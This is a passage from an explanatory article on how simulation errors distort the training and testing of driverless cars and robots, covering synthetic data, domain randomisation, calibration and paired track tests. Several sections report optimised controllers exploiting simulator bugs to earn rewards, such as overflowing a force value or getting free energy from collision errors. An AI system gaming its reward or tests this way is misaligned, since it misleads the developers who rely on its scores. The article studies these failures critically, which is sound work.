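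*A Synthetic-Driven Vision System for Assembly Step Recognition* (2026) describes a detector for factory parts that was trained only on synthetic images. It missed 1.5% of the objects in new synthetic images and 24.5% of those in 53,569 real images. Most of its detections were still correct, at 99.5% on synthetic images and 97.4% on real ones. The study presents this as successful transfer, which is reasonable for assembly work. The same pattern would be dangerous in a car, because a user who checked only the reported objects would find almost no errors and would not notice the missed objects.

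Developers would like to replace real fog images with synthetic ones because real ones are difficult to collect. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) trained detectors on clear images with artificial fog added. In real fog, these detectors did not convincingly outperform detectors trained on clear-weather images.

### Reinforcement learning in faulty physics

Suppose a car's controller trains by reinforcement learning, gaining a point for each second it saves and losing a thousand points for a collision. It repeatedly approaches a stopped lorry at 20 metres per second, in a simulator that assumes the dry-road deceleration of 8 metres per second squared. The simulated car needs 25 metres to stop, so the controller learns to brake just over 25 metres from the lorry, which avoids a crash without wasting time.

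On a wet road that allows only 5 metres per second squared, the car would reach the lorry at

v = √(20² − 2 × 5 × 25) ≈ 12 metres per second

or about 27 miles per hour. A human engineer would probably have added a margin for bad roads. Reinforcement learning tends to remove any margin that costs reward and brings no benefit in the simulator.

In this example, the error makes an ordinary action look safer than it is. Training can also produce actions that work only because of the error. Most of the well-known cases come from *digital evolution*, in which a program makes many varied copies of a design, keeps those with the highest scores and repeats the process. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers in the field.

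In one account, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures to swim in a simulator whose numerical errors grew when something moved fast. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly, and the resulting errors added energy that drove them through the water at impossible speeds. When Sims evolved creatures to jump, some knocked the corners of two body parts together, triggering a collision bug that threw them into the air.

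In another account, Robert Feldt tried in 1997 to evolve software for the equipment that stops planes landing on an aircraft carrier. The plane hooks a cable, and the software controls the pressure on two drums attached to it. The score favoured a smooth stop with little force on the plane and pilot. Feldt expected slow progress but got nearly perfect scores almost at once, even for heavy bombers. The evolved programs applied a force so large that the number didn't fit in the computer's memory and rolled over to zero. The simulator then treated a force that would have been extremely dangerous in reality as a perfectly gentle landing.

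Feldt noticed the bug because the scores were too good for a difficult problem. A bug that improved a score by 3% would have been less suspicious. Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 stories from 90 submissions, so the collection cannot show how often exploitation happens, and it over-represents cases that somebody caught.

Contact errors of the kind that threw Sims's creatures into the air still occur in modern software. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, studied simulated robots that put objects into containers. In one run, a robot placed a can in a basket and let go, and the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second in a single step. They traced such events to a fixed threshold in version 5.3.1 of PhysX, a widely used physics engine. It led the engine to report that the can overlapped the thin basket wall when the two were not touching.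 The typical false overlap was 21.5 millimetres, and the engine removed it within one step of 4 milliseconds, which takes a speed of

0.0215 m / 0.004 s ≈ 5.4 metres per second.

The error usually made these robots fail, and they were not exploiting it. But 19 successful runs of one robot controller contained such an event, mostly in the can task, where the can sometimes flew up and landed back in the basket. If a developer used the same success check as a training reward, the controller would earn the reward in those runs too.

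*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) describes a clearer recent case of exploitation. The simulator was a neural network that predicted how a four-legged robot would move. Singh, an independent researcher, trained walking controllers in three such networks and then ran them in a conventional physics simulator. In the networks, the controllers earned rewards of 3.8 to 5.1, compared with 2.1 for a controller trained in the version that the robot's original researchers had released. In the physics simulator, all three fell in every episode, while the lower-scoring controller fell in 10% of episodes.

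The recordings used to build the three networks contained 10,000 moments of walking and no falls, so the networks almost never predicted one. The controllers had also moved into unusual postures and commands, 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than those of a working controller. Singh calls this *model exploitation*, meaning that training led the controllers into a region where the learned simulator was wrong in their favour. Singh used a home-made physics simulator in place of a physical robot, though the original researchers' own controller walked in it and fell only once in 80 episodes.

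### Why optimisation finds the errors

All these cases have a simple statistical explanation. For any candidate controller,

simulated score = real score + error

where the error may be positive or negative. Training and selection favour a high simulated score. A candidate can get one by being good or by having a large positive error, and the score alone doesn't show which.

Imagine 1,000 candidates that are all equally good, with a real score of 90. The simulator is right on average, but it gives each candidate an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the developer picks the candidate with the highest simulated score, the choice depends entirely on the errors. The expected error of the winner, in standard deviations, is

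E = ∫ x · n · F(x)ⁿ⁻¹ · f(x) dx

where n is the number of candidates, f is the normal bell curve and F(x) is the chance that a single error is below x. For 1,000 candidates, E is about 3.2. The winner will typically score about 96.5 in the simulator and 90 in reality.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that a person who keeps choosing the option with the best estimate should expect disappointment on average, even when every individual estimate is unbiased. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces their results, in which the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations with three equal options and 1.54 with ten. It keeps growing as options are added, but more and more slowly, and would be about 4.9 with a million.

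The optimizer's curse is weaker when candidates differ in quality, as they usually do. Smith and Winkler simulated a choice among three options whose true values were one standard deviation apart. They first reported an expected disappointment of 0.22, but this figure was wrong because of an error in their simulation model. They corrected it to 0.54 in 2007, after a reader found that it was wrong.

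Selection in an imperfect simulator can still be useful. Suppose the real scores of the 1,000 candidates also vary around 90, with a standard deviation of 1. If both real scores and errors are normal and independent, the share of a candidate's apparent advantage that comes from error is, on average,

error variance / (error variance + real variance) = 4 / (4 + 1) = 80%.

The winner would now score about 97.2 in the simulator and 91.4 in reality. The developer would have found a better controller than average, but would badly overestimate how good it is. Smith and Winkler recommend correcting for this by shrinking each estimate towards the value expected beforehand. To do that, the developer needs to compare the simulator with reality and find out roughly how large its errors are.

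This correction is rare in at least one field. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) examined 55 papers on data-driven decisions from a leading management journal. All but two used estimated models to judge the chosen policy in a way that produces over-optimistic results. The paper also shows that splitting the data does not remove the problem, even when the models are accurate and well calibrated.

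Real training differs from the example with 1,000 candidates in some ways that weaken the selection effect and others that strengthen it. The effect is weaker when controllers are similar, because they share many of the simulator's errors. If an error in the virtual brakes adds 3 points to every score, the winner's score is too high, but the same candidate still wins. A thousand similar controllers may therefore produce only as much selection effect as a much smaller number of independent ones.

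On the other hand, simulator errors need not follow a normal distribution. Feldt's number overflow made a terrible landing appear nearly perfect, a far larger error than a normal distribution would plausibly produce. Reinforcement learning also moves the controller towards behaviour that scored slightly better in each round of training, rather than just choosing from a fixed list, so a small error in the controller's favour can draw it further into conditions that the simulator represents badly. The distance between Singh's failed controllers and the recorded data is consistent with this.

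### Randomising the simulator

One common remedy is *domain randomisation*. The developer draws a new value for tyre grip in each training run instead of using a fixed one, and may do the same for lighting, textures, sensor noise and delays. The controller or detector then has to work across the whole range of values. If the real values fall within that range, the developer does not need to know them exactly.

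Randomisation works against shortcuts because a feature that changes at random stops predicting the label. It works against exploitation when the exploit depends on one exact setting. Hofmeijer and colleagues report that several studies found that adding variation helped transfer to the real world more than making images more realistic. They add that some real variation may be impossible to predict, so no randomisation range is certain to include it.

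Robustness can also make a system more cautious. If the stopping car trains with decelerations from 3 to 9 metres per second squared and cannot detect which applies, it must start braking 67 metres from the lorry to be safe in every case, although 25 metres would be enough on a dry road. Some controllers reduce this caution by using recent experience to estimate the conditions. The robot-hand controllers in *ReDex* (2026) receive a history of joint positions and commands, and train with random variation in the objects, motors and sensor noise. After training, the developers still correct individual fingers on the physical hand because friction, weight and wear vary in reality.

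Randomisation fails when the randomised variations don't include the real effect, in the simplest case because a range is too narrow. On ice that limits braking to 2 metres per second squared, the cautious car needs 100 metres to stop and would reach the lorry at more than 11 metres per second. A developer who anticipated ice could widen the range to include it.

Simulation errors are harder to fix when the simulator has no parameter for the missing effect. *PGDG* (2026) describes a two-armed robot that handled a cardboard box. In 40 real trials of each task, the most common failure was slipping. The real cardboard compressed and its edges became rounder, while the simulator treated the box as perfectly rigid. Varying the simulated box's weight and friction could not make it soft. Even so, controllers trained on varied, physically simulated data beat those trained only on varied positions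 in all four tasks, apparently because they had learned to recover from small slips.

More variety in simulated training data can even hurt performance if it is the wrong kind. In *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, a detector trained on artificial fog of mixed density could match other detectors with 25% less data when the test fog was also artificial. On real fog, it did slightly worse than a detector trained on artificial fog of one fixed density. The study suggests that the extra variation may not have matched how real fog varies.

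Randomising a simulator's parameters does not remove bugs in the code that uses them. If a collision detector misses glancing contacts with cyclists, it will probably miss them on dry roads, on wet roads and at dusk. A controller can exploit an error like this no matter how many versions of the road it trains on.

### Adapting images and calibrating the simulator

Other remedies try to bring the simulation closer to reality. For images, a second neural network can redraw synthetic scenes in the style of photographs while leaving the objects where they are, so the developer can keep the original labels. A simpler method called PASTA adds random variation to the fine detail that synthetic images lack, and Hofmeijer and colleagues report that it significantly improves object detection on real images. Developers can also do the reverse and make each real image look more like the training data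 before the detector receives it.

These methods change only how images look, so they cannot correct a simulator in which pedestrians never run. Redrawing can also introduce errors. For example, the second network might blur a distant child into the hedge while the label still marks a child there. An image that looks real to a person may still differ from a real one for a neural network. Hofmeijer and colleagues describe an argument that converted images can still form a separate, synthetic category for the detector.

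Simulated data that closely matches one place may not help elsewhere. Synscapes is a synthetic dataset built to resemble Cityscapes, a set of real European street scenes. Jadon and colleagues found that a network trained on Synscapes scored 51.7 when labelling the pixels of Cityscapes images but only 35.4 on American images. A network trained on scenes from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, which imitates the United States, scored 45.1 on Cityscapes and 43.7 on the American images. A developer who tested only on European images would have chosen Synscapes, even for a car to be sold in America, where the game scenes were the better training data.

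Developers can correct a simulator's physics by *calibrating* it, which means adjusting its parameters until its output matches measurements. *ConCent* (2026) does this for robots that handle objects. Starting from one real demonstration, it adjusts the simulated contact surfaces until the virtual object moves as the real one did. It then extracts the sequence of contacts and trains the controller by reinforcement learning to reproduce it, so that the controller cannot learn to rely on contacts that never happen in reality. This protection requires the controller to stay close to the demonstration, so it would be less useful for a car that must handle situations nobody has recorded.

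Calibration can improve a simulator's measured accuracy and still lead to worse controllers. Singh adjusted 18 copies of the only learned simulator that had produced walking controllers, using data from the physics simulator that served as the test. All 18 copies became better at predicting that physics one step and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced controllers that failed to walk. Only two copies had become more accurate over 100 steps, the length of each training run. This evidence is limited to one robot and one original simulator, but it suggests that developers should check accuracy over the full length of a training run.

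Fixing a known bug directly is often the best remedy. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the faulty threshold in PhysX with the smaller one from a later version, the false contacts disappeared from 100 new runs of one robot controller, and its successes rose from 89 to 98. They also tried a cruder repair, limiting the speed at which the engine could push objects apart. This prevented violent throws but cut the same controller's success rate in another basket task from 87.5% to 50%, perhaps because the limit also weakened contacts that the robot needed.

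Fixing one simulation error can also expose another. Lehman and colleagues describe physicists who used digital evolution to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search put all the atoms at the same point, which the physicists' model had failed to forbid. After they corrected the model, the search found a different violation of physics, and the physicists then ended the collaboration.

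### Adding real data

Developers can also *fine-tune* a network, which means training it first on synthetic data and then for a shorter time on real data. Even a small amount can help greatly. In the lidar task on SemanticKITTI, Jadon and colleagues fine-tuned the synthetic-only network with different shares of the real labels:

| Share of real labels used | Score on real data |
|---|---|
| 0% | 28.2 |
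| 1% | 49.8 |
| 10% | 56.1 |
| 100% | 63.5 |

A network trained on all the real labels and no synthetic data scored 60.3, so fine-tuning with a tenth of the labels came fairly close. The comparison does not include a network trained only on the same 1% or 10% of the real labels, so it is hard to say how much the synthetic data contributed to those scores. Fine-tuning with all the labels did about as well as training on both kinds of data at once, which scored 63.1.

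Researchers do not fully understand why a little real data helps so much. Hofmeijer and colleagues suggest that it may correct shortcuts. They cite evidence that detectors trained on real and synthetic images differ mainly in their later layers, where the network combines simple features such as edges into objects. A few real images might be enough to change how the network combines these features without retraining it to recognise them.

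The choice of data for checking progress also matters. *How Real is CARLAs Dynamic Vision Sensor?* (2025) tested seven mixtures of real and simulated data for a traffic detector that used an event camera, which records changes in brightness instead of whole pictures. On a validation set that was 47% synthetic, balanced mixtures did best, and the mixture with the most real data did much worse. On entirely real test data, performance rose steadily with the share of real data, so a developer who trusted the partly synthetic set would have chosen the wrong mixture.

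Real data mainly correct an AI system's behaviour in the situations the data cover. Data from a month of ordinary driving can teach a detector how real cameras blur the edges of pedestrians, but may include no child running out from behind a van and no tyre losing its grip on ice. Developers simulate these events because they have few real examples, which also leaves them little data for correcting the simulation.

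## How an inaccurate test simulation hides real failures

Randomisation and real data remove some of the faults that simulated training introduces. Developers have to find the rest by testing, much of which they also do in simulation. A simulation error at this stage does not change the car, but it can let the car pass a test that it would fail on a real road.

### From a discrepancy to a wrong verdict

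A discrepancy between the simulation and reality first changes what the car senses or how it moves. The driving software may then choose a different action, or the same action may have a different effect, so the car ends up in a different place or at a different speed. The test verdict changes only if this difference moves the result past the threshold between pass and fail.

Take a car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) towards an obstacle 21 metres away. The car keeps its speed for a delay t, while the software recognises the obstacle and the brakes engage, and then slows at a steady rate a. It stops after a distance

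d = vt + v² / 2a

The simulator models a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 8 metres per second squared, but the real car has a delay of 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6.

| Delay | Braking | Stopping distance | Obstacle at 21 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s (simulated) | 8 m/s² (simulated) | 16.2 m | Car stops |
| 0.5 s (real) | 8 m/s² (simulated) | 19.0 m | Car stops |
| 0.3 s (simulated) | 6 m/s² (real) | 20.2 m | Car stops |
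| 0.5 s (real) | 6 m/s² (real) | 23.0 m | Car hits it |

The real car covers 6.9 metres before it starts to brake, which leaves 14.1 metres. It reaches the obstacle at

√(13.9² − 2 × 6 × 14.1) ≈ 4.9 metres per second

or about 18 km/h. An engineer who corrected one error at a time would see the car stop in both cases and might conclude that neither error mattered.

The real car hits any obstacle closer than 23.0 metres, but the simulated car hits only those closer than 16.2 metres, so the simulator is wrong only between those distances. If a test programme spreads its obstacles evenly between 10 and 60 metres, about 14% of the tests fall in that range and the simulator is right in the other 86%. But it misses just over half of the real failures, which all occur between 10 and 23.0 metres.

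Errors can also cancel at one speed but not at another. If the simulated car had the short delay and the weak brakes, and the real car had the long delay and the strong brakes, they would stop from 50 km/h in 20.2 and 19.0 metres, and the simulator would look accurate. At 100 km/h the gap would widen, with stopping distances of 73 and 62 metres, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed while the distance covered during the delay grows only in proportion to it.

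In closed-loop tests, the car can correct for some simulation errors as it drives. If the simulated steering turns a little too sharply, the car may stay on a wide road but run off a narrow bend, where it has no room to drift.

It is therefore hard to predict from the size of a discrepancy whether it will change a verdict, and research on the reality gap seldom answers that question. Lambertenghi and colleagues mapped 235 studies. Of these, 94% report some validation or measurement, but only 61 combine different kinds of metric, such as sensor accuracy and safety outcomes. According to their mapping, even this combination does not show which discrepancy changed a verdict. Paired tests at least show how often the verdicts differ.

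### Paired tests on a track

In an early comparison that used a full-size car, Fremont, Kim and colleagues built a virtual copy of a test site in California (*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, 2020). The comparison is now mainly of historical interest, because the car ran version 3.5 of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, which dates from January 2019. In the scenario, the car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian walked into the road, hesitated and walked on. The researchers varied when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating, and how long the hesitation lasted. A test failed if the centres of the car and pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other.

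Of 1,294 simulated tests, 2% failed. The team chose two of the failures and five of the passes and repeated them on the real track with a pedestrian dummy, in 23 runs total. The pass/fail result matched the simulation in 19 runs. Five of the eight runs based on simulated failures also failed on the track. In one of them, the car hit the dummy after the software failed to detect it for at least a second.

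One of the 15 runs based on simulated passes failed. The car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy. In simulation it had come no closer than 5.85 metres, the second-largest distance among the seven chosen tests, so the simulated margin did not indicate a risk of failure.

The simulator had thus flagged five of the six tests that failed on the track, but that share may overstate how many real failures it catches. The team chose which tests to repeat, and simulated failures were far more common among those tests than among all 1,294. If the track results held for the whole set, the 2% of tests that failed in simulation would fail on the track 62.5% of the time, or 1.25% of all tests. The 98% that passed in simulation would fail on the track one time in 15, or about 6.5% of all tests. The simulator would then catch only about one real failure in six.

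That estimate is based on a single failure and is probably much too pessimistic, since 10 of the 15 runs came from tests the team picked because they were close to failing. But it does show that when nearly every simulated test passes, even a low rate of wrong passes can mean the simulator misses more failures than it finds.

The real verdicts also varied. In five runs of one test, the closest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. A person started the dummy by hand after a countdown, so some of the variation came from the track equipment rather than the car or the simulator. Another run failed by six centimetres. A single track run is therefore an imperfect standard for judging a simulated verdict.

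### Paired tests with scaled cars

Small-scale cars make it cheaper to repeat physical tests. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) used an electric car one-sixteenth of full size and a simulator built to match it. They tested three neural networks that steer using camera images, both on a physical track and on a virtual copy of it.

In normal conditions, every network completed 50 laps without leaving the road, both in simulation and in reality. The team then altered the camera images while the car was driving, for example by adding blur, fog, noise or a pattern designed to mislead the network. Of 86 tests that the simulated car passed, the physical car failed 25. In 21 of those, it left the track and could not get back.

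Stocco and colleagues found that in normal conditions, the steering commands in simulation and reality were statistically indistinguishable, but the cars' paths were not. They suggest several reasons, including noisier images and a delay, left out of the simulator, before the physical car's mechanical parts respond to a command. An engineer who compared only the commands would have concluded that the simulator was accurate.

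An important weakness of the comparison is that the team trained separate networks for the simulated and physical cars, each on images from its own environment. Some of the 25 disagreements may therefore reflect differences between the networks.

A newer experiment avoids this problem. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested the same two driving systems on a small-scale car and in simulation. One was *end-to-end*, a single neural network that turns camera images into driving commands. The other was *modular*, which means it detects obstacles with lidar, plans a path and then follows it. An easy course had obstacles on straight sections, and a hard course had one on a bend and another just after the bend. A third course was in a room that the end-to-end network had not seen in training.

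They also tried two set-ups in between. In the first, the physical car drove while its software received fully simulated sensor data. In the second, called *mixed reality*, the software received real sensor data with some virtual objects added. The table gives the number of failed runs.

| System and course | Physical car | Simulation | Physical car, simulated sensors | Physical car, mixed reality |
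|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |

The physical car failed 7 of 29 runs and the simulated car failed 5 of 29, but no simulated failure occurred on a course where the same system failed physically. Someone who compared only the totals might miss this and think the simulator slightly optimistic but broadly right.

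The end-to-end network was trained on real camera images. On the hard course, it left the track in simulation and also in the physical car when it received simulated images. The simulated images, rather than the simulated steering, therefore probably caused the false alarms. In the new room, the real background interfered with the network's driving, but the network passed every test in simulation, probably because the simulated visuals stayed the same and hid how different the room was.

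To find out why the modular system had failed, the team bypassed its obstacle detection and gave it the true position of every obstacle. The system then completed all eight runs on the hard course, both physically and in simulation. The real failures had come from obstacle detection errors, which the simulator's clean lidar data had hidden.

The simulator's steering was also wrong. In separate tests, the radius of its left turns was 0.81 metres too small, an error of 45%. But once the software had the obstacles' positions, this error did not change any test result on the hard course, perhaps because the car kept correcting its path. A developer who started with the largest measured error in the car's movement would have left the failures hidden.

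Mixed reality reproduced the number of failures on every course, but it needs a physical car and a track and runs in real time, so a developer cannot run thousands of such tests overnight. Lambertenghi and colleagues used small cars indoors, with few runs per course, and their results may not carry over to full-size cars.

The next table compares the verdicts from the three experiments. The 2025 experiment did not pair individual runs, but any pairing gives the same four counts, because on every course at least one of the two versions either always passed or always failed.

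| Experiment | Correct pass | False confidence | False alarm | Correct fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fremont and colleagues, full-size car | 14 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Stocco and colleagues, scaled car, simulated passes only | 61 | 25 | – | – |
| Lambertenghi and colleagues, scaled car | 17 | 7 | 5 | 0 |

In the two experiments with all four counts, simulation caught five of six real failures in one and none of seven in the other. The counts are too small, and the tests too different, to give a general detection rate. But they show that a simulator built to copy a particular car and track can still miss most of that car's failures.

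### When training and testing share an error

In the braking example, the simulator gave the wrong result only for obstacles between 16.2 and 23.0 metres away. If the developer also trained the car in that simulator, the results will be wrong for more distant obstacles too. Like the controller that approached the stopped lorry, the car will learn to brake as late as the simulator allows, about 17 metres from an obstacle. It then passes every simulated test in which it sees the obstacle in time. The real car needs 23 metres to stop, so it hits every one of those obstacles at about 31 km/h.

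Training has moved the car's behaviour close to the simulator's boundary between pass and fail, where a small simulation error is enough to reverse the test result. A controller developed elsewhere might brake earlier for an unrelated reason and be safe despite the error.

New test scenarios do not solve this problem. Developers commonly keep some scenarios out of training to check that the system has learned a general skill rather than memorised particular cases. But if the new scenarios use the same virtual brakes as the training scenarios, the controller will pass them for the same wrong reason.

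Two different simulators can share an error. A team might train in one simulator and test in another after copying the same wrong brake settings into both. Both simulators might also use the same road map, which is missing a kerb. Measuring the real car's stopping distance would expose the wrong brake settings.

Training and test scenarios can also share human assumptions. If the engineers who write the training scenarios never think of a pedestrian who turns back halfway across the road, they will probably leave that pedestrian out of the tests, even though the simulator could represent one.

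### Whether a second simulator helps

One way to look for a simulator's errors is to repeat its tests in another developer's simulator. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) tested PeVi, an industrial system that warns drivers about pedestrians, in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. They used a simple scene with a car on a straight road and one pedestrian crossing from the right. In each simulator, an automated search varied the speeds and the pedestrian's position and direction to find collisions and near misses.

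Both simulators exposed weaknesses in PeVi. But when the team ran the same scenarios in both, the results differed notably in which tests violated the safety requirement and in how the car and pedestrian moved. The only consistent finding about the conditions for failure was that PeVi was likely to fail at car speeds above 72 km/h.

For the comparison, one researcher spent two months working with the original developers to move the set-up to Pro-SiVIC. The new connection lost about a fifth of its messages, so the team ran each scenario in Pro-SiVIC 20 times and used the most common result. Without physical tests, the team could not tell which simulator was right when the two disagreed.

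*Two is Better Than One* (Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues, 2023) proposes *digital siblings*, a method that tests the same lane-keeping network in two general-purpose simulators and combines the results. Each simulator generates its own difficult roads and then runs the other's, and the method reports a failure only where both agree. The pair predicted failures better than either simulator alone. However, the study checked these predictions against a third simulator that imitated a scaled car, not against the physical car, so it does not show how well they match real failures.

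*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* proposes MultiSim, a method that uses several simulators during the search for failures and favours those that appear in all of them. This helps developers avoid spending time on false alarms, but requiring agreement also discards any real failure that appears in only one simulator.

Imagine two simulators that each catch 80% of real failures and wrongly fail 10% of safe tests. If their mistakes are independent, the effect of combining them depends on the rule:

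| Rule | Real failures caught | Safe tests wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|
| One simulator alone | 80% | 10% |
| Fail only if both simulators fail | 64% | 1% |
| Fail if either simulator fails | 96% | 19% |

Counting a test as failed only when it fails in both simulators suits a developer who wants a short list of likely faults. When deciding whether to release a car, it is safer to count a failure in either simulator. If the simulators disagree, at least one must be wrong, which is a good reason to run a physical test.

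The 96% figure depends on the simulators making independent mistakes, and an experiment on ordinary software suggests they may not. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, had students at two universities independently write 27 programs from the same specification, then ran each program on a million test inputs. Most of the programs were very reliable, but the programmers tended to go wrong on the same difficult cases. Two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, far more often than independent mistakes would have produced.

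Simulator developers could do the same. Wet roads, glare and indecisive pedestrians are hard for everyone to model, and many teams use the same textbook formulas or physics engine. If the two simulators in the table both miss the same 10% of real failures, the either-fails rule catches 90% of failures instead of the 96% expected if the simulators' errors were independent, so it misses two and a half times as many.

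Making two simulators look alike for a fair comparison can add to the hazards that both miss. Biagiola and colleagues gave their simulators the same two-lane road on a flat green plane, so that different scenery could not cause differences in the results. But any hazard missing from that scene was missing from both simulators.

*SimFusion* deliberately pairs a fast, simple simulator with a slow, detailed one. Sorokin and colleagues ran 592 scenarios in both. The pass/fail results matched in 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX, a program that plans a car's path. Nearly all the matching results were passes. Both simulators showed a failure in only 1.7% of all scenarios, and the simple one missed failures far more often than it raised false alarms.

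SimFusion uses these results to predict which scenarios will turn out the same in both simulators. It runs those scenarios in the simple simulator and the rest in the detailed one. On average, it found 2.1 times as many failures as the detailed simulator alone, with 31% fewer runs of the detailed simulator. The team counted only failures that occurred in the detailed simulator, but did not require them to occur on a real road.

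When the team reran a sample of the simple simulator's passing tests in the detailed simulator, 20% of the emergency-braking tests and 16% of the FrenetiX tests failed. SimFusion finds failures efficiently, but a pass in its simple simulator is weak evidence that a particular scenario is safe.

### What an imperfect simulator can still find

The best argument for using imperfect simulators is that simulated failures are easier to check than simulated passes. A failure comes with a particular scenario that engineers can repeat on a track. If the real car fails there too, the fault is real, however crude the simulator.

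Fremont and colleagues used their simulator this way. Each track run took 10 to 15 minutes, so running all 1,294 tests on the track would have taken more than 200 hours. The team used the simulations to find two dangerous cases, including the one that led to the collision. The plotted results showed no simple relationship between the pedestrian's movements and the danger, so the team could easily have missed these cases by choosing a few tests by hand.

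Even simple simulators can find real bugs. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) cites earlier research in which low-fidelity simulation exposed bugs in a robot's navigation system. Many faults lie in a system's decisions, and a simulator does not need realistic images to reveal them. In four of the six unsafe track runs, for example, Apollo kept switching between giving way to the pedestrian and driving past. However, one of those four runs came from a test that had passed in simulation.

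The number of failures a simple simulator finds depends on the scenario. In *SimFusion*'s emergency-braking scenario, three-hour searches that used only the simple simulator found an average of 17 confirmed failures, compared with 76 for the detailed simulator. In the scenario where another car cut in front, the simple simulator found none in six searches, while the detailed one found an average of 129.

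A track test can also miss a real fault. Fremont and colleagues repeated two simulated failures on a track, and in one of these scenarios the car failed two of four runs. If the car really fails that test half the time, a single run will miss the fault half the time, and an engineer may dismiss the simulation's correct warning as a false alarm.

Supporting a claim that a system has no serious faults requires a much more accurate simulator than finding a fault does. One confirmed failure proves that a fault exists, but a pass is informative only if the simulator includes every effect that could have caused a failure. If the simulated brakes are stronger than the real ones, every run contains that error, and adding runs with more roads and pedestrians cannot reveal it.

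Automated searches make this imbalance worse. They are designed to find tests in which the car performs badly, so they tend to select scenarios where the simulator's errors make the car look worse than it is. Physical tests can identify the resulting false alarms. The searches tend to pass over scenarios where the errors make the car look better than it is, and nobody has a reason to repeat those scenarios on a track.

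Developers can find these hidden failures by physically repeating some of the tests that passed in simulation, as well as those that failed. Fremont and colleagues found their one case of false confidence only because they did this. Repeating a random sample of passes can reveal unexpected simulation errors, while tests with narrow margins are the most likely to have a different result after a small simulation error.

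Stocco and colleagues tried choosing which simulated passes to repeat physically by how uncertain the neural network was during the simulated drive. They measured uncertainty by processing each image several times with random parts of the network switched off and seeing how much the steering command varied. Repeating only the 42 tests with above-median uncertainty would have found 21 of the 25 hidden failures and avoided about half the physical testing. In all four failures it would have missed, the car left the track and could not get back.

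## Simulators that are themselves learned models

Most simulators described so far calculate movement from equations and build their scenes from artist-made objects. In a *learned simulator*, a model trained on recordings generates the images, the physics or the other road users. The networks that Singh's walking controllers exploited were learned simulators. Developers of driverless cars use three main kinds, often together.

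| Kind | Input | Output | Characteristic failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene reconstruction | Images from a real drive and the camera's position for each one | The same place from a new viewpoint | Blur, gaps and floating fragments away from the recorded path |
| Generative world model | Earlier frames and the car's latest action, often with a map and a text description | The next frames of sensor data | Believable content that is wrong, and quality that declines over time |
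| Learned road user | The road layout and the recent movements of everyone nearby | That road user's next movement | Normal behaviour in ordinary traffic, unrealistic behaviour in rare conflicts |

An engineer can fix a wrong braking value in an ordinary simulator by changing one number, but a learned simulator's errors are spread over its weights. Correcting one usually takes more training, which can also change other behaviour.

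### Scenes rebuilt from recorded drives

A *neural radiance field* is a network that takes a point in space and a viewing direction and returns the colour and density there. To draw a pixel, the software follows a line from the camera into the scene and adds up the colours along it. *Gaussian splatting* replaces the network with a very large number of soft-edged coloured blobs, which the software projects onto the image. During training with either method, the software redraws the scene from the recorded camera positions and adjusts the model until the results match the real images. The developer can then move the virtual camera to view the scene from other positions.

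The recording determines the simulated scene only where the original camera pointed. If the real car stayed in its lane and the simulated one swerves left, the virtual camera may face a side of a van that the original camera never recorded. *NVIDIA OmniDreams*, a 2026 technical report on NVIDIA's driving simulator, lists blurred detail, ghost images, missing regions and floating shapes as typical results. Walking pedestrians are also hard to reconstruct because their bodies change shape as they move. The images therefore tend to be worst when the car swerves around a person, which is when the test matters most.

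Near the recorded path, reconstructed scenes can work much better than artist-made ones. In *Cam2Sim*, Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2026) tested a network that steers using camera images. It drove a modified Volkswagen Passat, kept to 20 km/h, along 450 metres of a residential street in Munich. They then rebuilt the street in CARLA and ran the same network there, once with CARLA's own images and once with images from Gaussian splatting.

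| | Real street | Gaussian splatting | CARLA images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Share of the route completed | 100% | 100% | 20–23% |
| Share of the path outside the driving corridor | 0% | 67.3% | – |

CARLA's images produced three false alarms, two in which the car left the road and one in which it hit another car. Splatting removed these, but the simulated car was still outside the driving corridor for two-thirds of its path, by about half a metre on average. On a street narrowed by parked cars, half a metre could determine whether the car hits one. The simulated car also steered more smoothly than the real one.

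Every real run succeeded, so the experiment could not show whether the street rebuilt by splatting would expose a real failure. The rebuilt street also had no moving traffic.

### World models that generate the next frame

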